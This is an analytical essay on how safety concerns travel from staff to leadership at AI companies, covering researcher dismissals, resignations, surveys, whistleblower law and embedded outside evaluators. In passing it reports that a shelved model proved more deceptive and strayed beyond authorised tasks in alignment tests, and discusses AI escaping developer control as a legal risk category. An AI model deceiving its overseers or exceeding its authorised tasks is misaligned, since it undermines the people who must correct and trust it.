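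David Robinson's resignation is weaker evidence of fear. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next. He wanted rigor closer to that of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices.

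Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that the company's "culture is broken" and that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". TechCrunch, whose account Bot Mutiny summarizes, reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals. His criticism, as these outlets describe it, is about haste. Staff can object loudly even when an organization rushes, so the essay does not establish that people at OpenAI were afraid to object.

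Other evidence suggests that many staff did speak up. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining the term "pacing" and count 394 signatories from OpenAI. The 2024 letter on the right to warn had only four signatories who worked at OpenAI at the time.

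However, the 2024 signatories criticized how AI companies treated their own critics, while the petition concerned the pace of the whole industry. Some executives of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown. Signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is probably also safer than being the only one to tell a manager that a particular model is not ready.

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that bad news could reach decision-makers. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but decided not to, as Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the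 tasks it was authorized to do. Somebody had to report those results, and the company gave up the planned launch because of them.

The tests were a formal procedure, though, so the staff who ran them had a duty to report the results. A researcher who notices a problem outside the planned tests has to decide for herself whether to mention it. OpenAI was also under heavy public scrutiny in September, which may have made its executives unusually willing to listen.

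Executives had reportedly been less receptive earlier in the year. According to Constantin, the House Democrats' letter cites The New York Times for the claim that two employees had warned executives about inadequate monitoring of the newest models during testing. The warning came months before the incident that METR investigated. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the information reached the executives but did not change their decision. Colleagues who heard about it would have had a reason to think that speaking up was futile, whether or not they were afraid.

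The petition and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra both came before the news of the dismissals, so they are consistent with the letter's claim that staff had been able to disagree openly "until last week", and if anything support it. There is much less evidence about what staff did from October onward, and so about whether that culture of open disagreement survived.

The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. So far it has not. In mid-November, the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements are some evidence that OpenAI still wanted outside scrutiny, but they don't show whether an ordinary employee felt free to contact METR without being asked.

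### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Wang's case should be the easiest to check. IT records should show when she asked the department to remove her access and whether it did. The email system may show how many of the executive's messages she opened, and the executive can say whether Wang reported the mistake within minutes. One accidental click, reported at once, would fit her account, while repeated visits to the inbox would support OpenAI's claim that she broke the rules more than once.

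In Korbak and Balesni's cases, the most useful documents would be the policies in force on the days they communicated with outsiders, along with any drafts written during the investigation. An investigator could compare these with the messages they sent. METR, which declined to comment to NPR, presumably has its own copies of what Korbak sent. Written reasons from OpenAI would show which messages it objected to, and dated notes from its investigation would show whether those objections predated the dismissals.

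Proof that the three broke a rule would not show that the violation was the real reason OpenAI dismissed them, just as Wells Fargo's personnel files could not rule out retaliation. The investigator would also need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things but had not been outspoken about safety. If ten others had shared similar material and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain why it dismissed these three.

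The Safety and Security Committee could keep the files private by having an independent lawyer examine them and publish only the conclusions. Readers would have to trust the lawyer, as they did with WilmerHale's review of Altman's removal, but the three researchers could at least see the accusations and answer them.

Staff surveys from before and after 1 October could help to show whether the dismissals silenced anyone. Like the NHS survey, they should have separate questions on whether staff feel safe speaking up and whether they expect it to get results. The results should also be compared between teams that work with outside groups and teams that do not. Suppose the share who feel safe falls from 70% to 50% in teams that work with outside groups, and from 70% to 65% in the others. The extra 15-point fall would suggest that the dismissals had particularly damaged work with outsiders, rather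 than just lowering morale everywhere.

Even a good survey would miss people who had already resigned. Employees who have read that OpenAI checked their colleagues' personal phones may not believe a promise of anonymity. An outside organization would therefore probably have to collect the answers and keep them from OpenAI.

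## Evidence from other AI companies

Elon Musk's lawsuit brought OpenAI's internal messages into court and made its former leaders testify under oath. Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta comes from published policies, leaks and former employees. These sources often show whether a company kept a public promise, but seldom what its staff told their managers.

### Anthropic's changing promises

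In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It has since revised the policy several times. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who uses privileged access to steal a model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research publicly criticized the change and its timing. Anthropic may have decided that the old wording demanded more than the risk justified, or it may have weakened the standard because it could not meet it in time.

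In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors didn't. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. An employee who had joined because of the 2023 promise could reasonably feel that the company had broken its word. But Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons, so staff and the public could refer to the same text. The change may still have made it harder for some staff to argue internally for stopping. A researcher who thought a model's safeguards were inadequate could once cite the policy, but now she would have to persuade executives that stopping would do some good.

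Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained another reversal to staff. The company had ruled out taking Saudi money in 2024, but in July 2025 WIRED published a leaked message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it, but argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf capital. He also expected outsiders to accuse the company of hypocrisy.

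Some employees may have trusted Amodei less after reading this. But he told them about the change, gave his reasons and acknowledged the downside, so his message was not inconsistent in the sense used here. The leak could do some harm if it made executives less willing to write candidly to staff.

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, another founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included promises not to criticize the company. He said Anthropic was removing these terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee's silence meant they had no criticisms, much as with OpenAI's exit agreements.

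### The researcher who resigned from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence.

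Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also said researchers could see the dangers clearly but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

The day after he resigned, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the company would eventually cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). On 5 October he told the New York City Council that AI companies "run on a startup mindset" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Logan Graham, representing Anthropic at the same hearing, said the company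 welcomed "smart regulation" and had to work relentlessly to reduce the risks.

In these accounts, Coxon accuses Anthropic's leaders of making a reckless choice about dangers they already understand, but not of lying to staff or stopping anyone from reporting a problem. He had spent only four months of his three years in the industry at Anthropic, so he had seen much more of OpenAI. He left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, so he was probably not acting for money, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

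Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Huamani counted two current employees who responded in agreement.

Their replies are some evidence that Anthropic's staff can say alarming things without expecting to lose their jobs. But Hubinger is senior, and Amodei has warned for years that AI could be catastrophic, so Hubinger was not contradicting his chief executive about the danger. A junior researcher who finds a flaw in a particular model a week before its launch would be taking a different risk.

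### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a document summarizing the model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. In July 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models, including the results of safety evaluations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it also joined other leading AI companies in promising to be open about how they manage severe risks.

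Google said the March release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. If that description is fair, the company could argue that its promise did not yet apply. But the public was already using the model, and for 22 days outside researchers had no report on it. In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation.

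Google's executives may have had every test result on the day of the release, even though the public report came late. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the testers' original findings with the documents the executives read before approving the release.

### Google DeepMind and the Pentagon

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives a much fuller account of how Google DeepMind's managers answered staff who objected to military contracts. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to permit "all lawful use" of their models. Turner writes that he feared this would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Throughout March, he says, senior managers assured him that Google's leaders cared about these issues too and would not sign such a deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought the leaders would sign, but as far as he could tell it persuaded none of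 the managers.

Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight arrangements. On 1 April he messaged Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. By Turner's account, they did not reply until he reminded them. One then referred him to more junior colleagues, who said he would hear nothing for months. Google signed a deal before the end of April. Turner found out from a group chat on Signal, and says Google never announced the deal internally.

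The managers' assurances were wrong, but they were predictions that the managers may have believed. Turner does not identify anyone who gave an assurance while knowing that Google would sign. Colleagues who believed the managers would have had less reason to object before the terms were settled.

Turner's stronger example of inconsistency concerns Google's AI principles. In 2018 Google said it would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new principles that dropped both prohibitions, but he later told staff that nothing about the principles had changed. He may have meant that Google still weighed benefits against harms, as it had in 2018. But an employee who thought the prohibitions were the principles would have wrongly concluded that the prohibitions still applied.

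Google's staff continued to speak out. About 250 signed a petition that Turner organized, and Fortune (2026) reports that more than 600 signed an open letter against the deal. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, some 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. Turner called the deal "shameful" on X while he still worked at Google. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at the lab, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders.

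The more likely damage is that employees come to see raising concerns as futile. Hassabis received Turner's proposal and asked for an evaluation, but Turner never learned that anyone had carried it out. Someone who saw this might later put less effort into raising a problem with a model. However, Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so objections sometimes work. His account is also one side of a dispute about contracts, and he does not allege that anyone softened or withheld a safety test.

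### xAI

Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, also signed the Seoul commitments. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said it would issue a revised version within three months. The revision appeared in August, more than three months late. xAI had already released Grok 4 on 9 July, and it did not publish a model card for it until 20 August.

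Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in July that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI's leaders may have known much more about the model than the public did, as Google's leaders may have about Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI damaged its credibility by missing its own deadline, but that is not evidence that anyone gave Musk a misleading report.

Firsthand accounts from xAI's staff are scarce. In February 2025 an engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, resigned and said the company had told him to delete a post about Grok 3 or lose his job. The post ranked AI models by how well he expected them to write code, with Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's. His experience might make colleagues more careful in public, but a company can restrict posts about an unreleased product and still welcome internal criticism.

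### Meta

Meta, which makes the Llama models, committed in its February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. Staff have not publicly described how Meta applied this rule to a particular model, but there are accounts of how the company handled other unwelcome information.

In September 2025 two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. They said the company's lawyers had interfered with what researchers could study and record. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. Meta could have approved that many studies while its lawyers still kept researchers from asking the most awkward questions. If Sattizahn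 and Savage are right, some information never made it into a report to executives. But their testimony concerns virtual reality products, and the alleged motive, avoiding legal trouble, could exist under a consistent leader too.

In January 2026 Reuters described internal documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. In them, safety staff objected to letting minors use chatbots capable of romantic role-play, and employees described Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, as favoring looser restrictions. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively. The objections in these documents were blunt, so if executives ignored them, it was not because staff had softened them.

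Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an example closer to upward distortion. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Meta's staff had "fudged" Llama 4's performance test results "a little bit", and that Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved. This suggests that Zuckerberg had received too favorable a picture. But LeCun had left to start his own company, and his example concerned performance, not safety. A team under pressure to match its competitors would have the same reason to exaggerate even if its leader were consistent.

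### Surveys of AI workers

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Movchan Agency survey that was in the news in October 2026. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once.

The question covers much more than safety. An engineer who let a salesperson exaggerate a chatbot's accuracy would count among the 82%, even if the engineer had reported every dangerous flaw. The 82% also includes anyone who stayed quiet even once. If each worker had 50 concerns and an independent 97% chance of raising each one, about 78% of workers would still have stayed silent at least once.

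The survey's 82% is also not obviously high. More than twenty years earlier, Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees from various industries, and 34 of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue. The two studies asked different questions of different people, so the similarity proves little, but the survey gives no reason to think AI workers are unusually quiet.

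The reasons people gave for staying silent are more informative. Of those who had stayed silent, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity. An honest chief executive could promise not to punish employees who spoke up, but could not promise that other companies would hire them. But the survey does not establish how common silence is at the leading labs. "AI workers" can include people who add a chatbot to a shop's website, and start-ups of every kind pay their staff in equity. Estimating the rate at Anthropic or Google DeepMind would require a large enough sample of their employees, recruited in a way that did not mainly attract people with grievances.

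Other surveys cover different groups or questions. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports on research by Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses. About 30% of the employees surveyed felt unsafe telling their employer about an AI tool's harmful or unethical behavior because they feared retaliation. The survey covered people who use AI at work, not people who build it. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers about their views of the technology's risks. Their views don't show whether they would tell a manager about a failed safeguard.

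### Why the companies are hard to compare

OpenAI looks worst on this evidence partly because much more has become public about it than about other companies. Suppose a company's leaders contradict themselves about safety in ten internal messages. If a lawsuit gives each message an independent 60% chance of becoming public, the chance that outsiders see none of them is about 1 in 10,000. If outsiders rely on leaks, and each message has only a 5% chance of getting out, that chance is about 60%. In the leaks case, someone who started with even odds that the company had ten such messages rather than none should still think there is a 37% chance that the messages exist after seeing none.

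Lawsuits also affect which documents the public sees. Musk's lawyers looked for evidence that Altman was dishonest, while New Mexico's looked for evidence that Meta had endangered children. So neither set of documents is a fair sample of how a company makes decisions, and comparing them is not a sound way to rank Altman and Zuckerberg.

Companies also differ in how much they disclose voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent representatives to the New York hearing, while xAI's parent responded to a subpoena but was not expected to send anyone, Chen (2026) reported that morning in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. Anthropic now gives six staff at the evaluator METR access similar to its employees', so outsiders may soon find more problems there than at less open companies. A detailed policy also gives critics more to check. They could measure how late xAI's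 framework was only because xAI had set a date.

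## Measures to protect the flow of safety information

Written records can make what leaders tell colleagues as easy to check as a published deadline. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of such records at an AI lab, so the argument for them rests mainly on cases where a missing record did harm. The evidence on how to change managers' behavior is stronger. AI companies have also begun to let outside assessors work on their premises.

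### Clearances that name their author

People often hear secondhand that a model has passed a check or may skip one. These claims would be safer to rely on if labs accepted a clearance only when the person with the authority to give it had written, signed and dated it. This would guard against leaders misreporting someone else's opinion and teams working from different assumptions.

Suppose a chief executive tells the head of engineering that the lawyers see no need for a safety review of an updated model. The general counsel remembers saying that the model could skip the review only if it was no more capable than its predecessor. Under the rule, the head of engineering looks for the signed opinion before she cancels anything. She finds one dated 3 March: "No new review needed if biology scores are no higher than the current model's." The scores are higher, so the review goes ahead, as it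 would have if she had found no opinion. If the opinion had set no conditions, she would have known that the general counsel's memory was wrong.

The note reveals the conflict between the two accounts before the launch, but not whether the chief executive lied or misunderstood. The lab can decide whether to review the model without knowing which. Murati got similar protection for GPT-4 Turbo by calling OpenAI's general counsel, but a junior researcher could read a signed note without having to question an executive.

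The rule fails if executives pressure the lawyer into signing. It can also slow decisions, though a one-page note takes little time to write and the company can set a deadline for it. If the deadline passes, the review should go ahead, because otherwise a model would be approved just because the lawyer was late.

A harder problem is that lawsuits can expose written records. Companies that fear this may put less in writing, as two former researchers accused Meta of doing. Keeping the legal reasoning in a separate confidential document would reduce the risk but not remove it.

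### One file for each decision

A shared decision file would more directly address the problem of teams working from different assumptions. For each release, it would list the intended users, the launch date, the test results and their limitations, the signed clearances and any unresolved objections. Every team would work from the same version, and the software would log each change. If one team expected two hundred testers and another a general launch, the entry for intended users would expose the mismatch, provided both teams had to confirm it.

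The file also reduces the damage from softened summaries. In the earlier example, an awkward detail that had to pass through four people's reports had about a 66% chance of reaching the board. If there is a 90% chance that the researcher records the detail in the file herself, there is a 90% chance that the directors can find it there, however mild the later summaries are.

Directors still have to look at the information they receive. Wells Fargo's directors overlooked sales violations in long packets of documents for years. A short front page on each packet listing unresolved problems would help. A change log would also have recorded who deleted the number of dismissals from the draft for the bank's Risk Committee.

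A file this complete would be valuable to a thief or a competitor. The lab could keep model designs and the exact wording that defeats a safeguard in a restricted annex. The main file could record who holds the annex and which decision it affects. But an executive could then hide embarrassing results by calling them sensitive, so someone outside that executive's control should be able to read both parts.

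### Recorded dissent

Directors can mistake silence for agreement partly because they don't know who has examined the evidence. Before a release, the lab could ask each relevant expert to choose one of three answers: "I agree", "I disagree, for these reasons" or "I have not examined this". The last answer stops directors from assuming that someone who hasn't examined the evidence agrees.

Asking an expert directly probably also makes objecting easier, because the expert no longer has to decide whether to interrupt a launch. NASA's formal dissent process records both sides' arguments, but an engineer has to start it.

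Frightened people may choose "I agree". The board's staff could collect the answers and remove the names before executives see them, although this gives little protection in a team of three. Answers can also become routine, with everyone agreeing because everyone agreed last time.

Some objections will be wrong or self-interested. A researcher might want to delay a rival's project, or an employee who expects to be dismissed might raise a concern to look like a whistleblower. Dated records help here too, because they show whether the concern or the threat of dismissal came first. Even if only one objection in ten is right and each takes two days to check, the lab spends 20 days of work for each real problem it finds, which is a small amount of work to find a serious flaw. An objection should therefore be enough to start a check, and the lab should decide whether to stop a launch based on the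 results.

### Direct access to the board

Safety information is less likely to be distorted on its way to the board if the head of safety can speak to directors without going through the chief executive. These private meetings should take place on fixed dates, because requesting one could look like an accusation. Sutskever sent OpenAI's directors a secret memo because he thought Altman would suppress the discussion. With regular private meetings, he might have needed less secrecy.

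Access to the board is not enough on its own. Wells Fargo's chief risk officer reported to the board regularly but didn't give directors the number of dismissals. Directors could ask the same questions at every private meeting, such as which recommendations executives had rejected and which findings were missing from the board's papers.

The head of safety will also have reason to be cautious about what she reports if the chief executive can dismiss her without anyone else's approval. The board could require its safety committee to approve her dismissal and any large cut to her budget. But the committee should check her claims with the other people involved, because directors hear only one side of a dispute in a private meeting with her.

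### A trial of better meetings

Records are useful only if people are willing to put bad news in them. The best experimental evidence on increasing that willingness comes from Sandoz, then a division of the drug company Novartis, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety*. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) describes a randomized trial that encouraged managers to meet each team member regularly and varied what the meetings covered. The November 2022 version reports more than 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees, while a later version uses data on just over 500 teams and 4,300 employees.

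Meetings about employees' psychological needs increased psychological safety, but meetings about carrying out tasks did so only where psychological safety was moderate. The program also improved employees' views of their leaders and of how innovative their teams were. Castro and colleagues found it particularly effective in majority-male teams and in teams with junior leaders.

Teams were randomly assigned to each kind of meeting, so this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey comparing good and bad managers. The meetings are also cheap, and an AI lab could easily copy them. However, people who feel safer may still not report a failed safeguard if they think speaking up is pointless. A team lead who listens well but cannot delay a launch may therefore change little. If she promises extra testing time and executives then refuse it, the meetings could even make her look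 dishonest.

### Boeing's reporting channels

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US Congress ordered an expert review of the company's safety culture in 2020. The FAA, America's aviation regulator, published the panel's report in February 2024. The report drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

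Boeing employees told the panel that they distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, the company's reporting program, and preferred to go to their managers. Axios' *Review finds "disconnect" between Boeing management and staff on safety* (2024) quotes the panel's concern that confusion about the reporting systems might discourage people from using them. Koenig (2024) adds that safety training and procedures were constantly changing.

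Reporting a problem to a manager can be the quickest way to fix it, but the manager then decides whether anyone else hears about it. Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA also doubted that they could raise issues without retaliation. According to Flying's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*, many employees feared that reporting a problem that could delay a delivery might affect their pay or furlough ranking. Safety testers at an AI lab are in a similar position when their results could delay a launch.

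Boeing promoted the slogan "Seek, Speak & Listen", but The Air Current reports that the panel saw little or no attention to seeking or listening. The company was therefore asking employees to take the risk of speaking without doing enough to find out their concerns or respond to them. Boeing also gave the panel no quantifiable measures, so the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring whether its safety initiatives worked.

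The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, but that is not evidence that employees now trust the channels. Counting reports would not show trust either, because Wells Fargo's ethics line received many calls that did not change the sales goals, and NHS guardians hear concerns they have no power to resolve.

An AI lab could check whether randomly chosen employees know where to report a problem, and measure how long they wait for an answer after reporting one. It could also plant a harmless but obvious fault in a set of test results and see whether the safety panel hears about it. The lab should tell staff that it runs such exercises, because secret tests could create the distrust they are meant to detect.

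### What the law protects

Legal protection for whistleblowers mainly addresses fear of punishment. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first US state law written specifically for developers of the most advanced AI models. Europe has a broader whistleblower law, and a bill in Congress would cover the whole United States.

| Law or bill | Who qualifies | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
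|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended by the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others | Breaches of EU law in areas the directive covers, including the AI Act | The employer or public authorities; the public only in limited circumstances |
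| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific public danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the employer |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The AI must also contribute in one of several ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An employee who reports such a risk needs reasonable cause to believe that it exists, so the law can protect a report that is honestly mistaken but not one that is made up.

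A researcher who tests a model's biology safeguards would probably qualify because that is her job. But breaking them in three of twenty attempts might not show a specific and substantial danger. The other ground may suit her better. The act requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she could report that her company was breaking its framework without showing that disaster was close. But a chief executive who merely told two teams different launch dates would not necessarily have broken the act.

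This part of SB 53 would probably not protect a salesperson who learned about the same flaw, or an independent contractor. An older California law might still protect the salesperson for internal and government reports, but neither law generally covers telling METR or a reporter. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks the law probably should not protect such disclosures to private groups. One reason for caution is that an employee could otherwise give valuable model designs to any organization that claimed to work on safety.

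SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, which could reduce the sense of futility that staff felt at Stafford Hospital when their forms disappeared. Directors and officers receive the reports at least quarterly, but a report accusing one of them does not have to go to that person.

The EU rules protect more people, and they cover reports that don't involve a threat of catastrophe. Since August 2026 they have also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. If an employer punishes someone after a protected report, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. However, EU countries apply these rules through their own laws, so a researcher employed in San Francisco may find them hard to use.

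Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025, but it had not become law by the end of the year. In September 2026 the Trump administration turned to a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Scorah and Turner, 2026) argues that companies share only what they choose under such arrangements. Koch has a professional interest in stronger protection because he helps AI whistleblowers, but the accord does not give employees who lose their jobs a right to sue.

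### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors can compare what a company tells the public with what it knows, and may notice problems that employees have stopped mentioning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that in October 2026 the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions.

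Altman promised similar access in September, but the terms OpenAI agreed with its assessors in November are narrower. The table is based on the published terms for METR, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
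| Right to publish | Publishes its results | Controls its report, but cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI | Publishes two reports, with restrictions on what employees say |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove any non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
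| Right to explain the limits | Can disclose whether redactions affected important findings | Can disclose refused requests and the effect of redactions | Can explain how the conditions limited its work |

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an assessor can add. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

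Readers of the public version got a firmer impression than Anthropic's own analysis supported. The public and private statements could both be true, however, so this was not a clear case of inconsistent messages. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

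Readers cannot easily check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is serious because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger METR was assessing. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe the important evidence it could not discuss.

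Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that verdicts without evidence are unsatisfactory, because publishing evidence and methods lets other scientists recognize evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company. Suppose half of companies have a serious hidden problem, and every sound company gets a clean report. A strict evaluator also gives clean reports to 10% of the companies with a problem, while a friendly one gives them to 80%. After a clean report, the chance of a hidden problem is about 9% with the strict evaluator and 44% with the friendly one. A reader who can't see the evidence may not know which kind of evaluator wrote the report.

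Assessors may go easy on a company because they need its money or permission. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can refuse its requests for more access. An assessor that publishes a harsh report could lose the chance to assess the company again. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

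OpenAI's limits on assessors' contact with staff matter most for detecting inconsistent leadership. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A researcher without that approval could not privately tell Apollo that her manager had softened a test result. After the dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, she might reasonably decide not to try. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

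Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying it can disclose any refusal to confirm. The confirmation rule reduces the risk of publishing a false or self-interested accusation, but it gives OpenAI too much influence over claims about its own managers. An independent lawyer could check such claims instead.

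Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages are an obvious place to look for contradictory instructions to different teams. The assessors are mostly examining models, tests and monitoring, so they could do this work well and still learn little about what executives tell their staff.

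Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. This delay is sensible when publication would help an attacker, but if the finding is that an executive ignored a warning, a long delay mainly protects the executive. A fixed limit on delays, with immediate notice to the board, would allow urgent repairs before publication while keeping directors informed.

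### When the chief executive is the source

A chief executive who gives people conflicting messages can also interfere with many of the measures meant to expose the conflicts, so each measure needs some protection that the chief executive cannot remove alone.

| Measure | How the chief executive could defeat it | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Signed clearances | Pressure the signer or overrule the opinion | The board's safety committee sees the opinion and the reasons for overruling it |
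| Decision file | Make promises that never enter the file | Nobody may treat an unrecorded promise as permission |
| Recorded dissent | Keep objections from directors | The committee's own staff collect them |
| Access to the board | Dismiss the head of safety | Dismissal requires the committee's approval |
| Better team meetings | Break promises that managers made in good faith | Managers promise only what they control |
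| Anonymous internal reports | Use an investigator who reports to the chief executive | An outside lawyer investigates for the committee |
| Outside assessors | Narrow their access or end the agreement | The committee controls the agreement |

Signed clearances are probably the most useful of these against false claims about what someone else has approved, because the named author can contradict the chief executive in writing. They help less when the chief executive makes the final decision, as at OpenAI. In that case, the best protection is a record that goes to directors automatically and includes the reason for any overruling. Team meetings are the weakest remedy, since a good manager cannot make an unreliable chief executive keep a promise.

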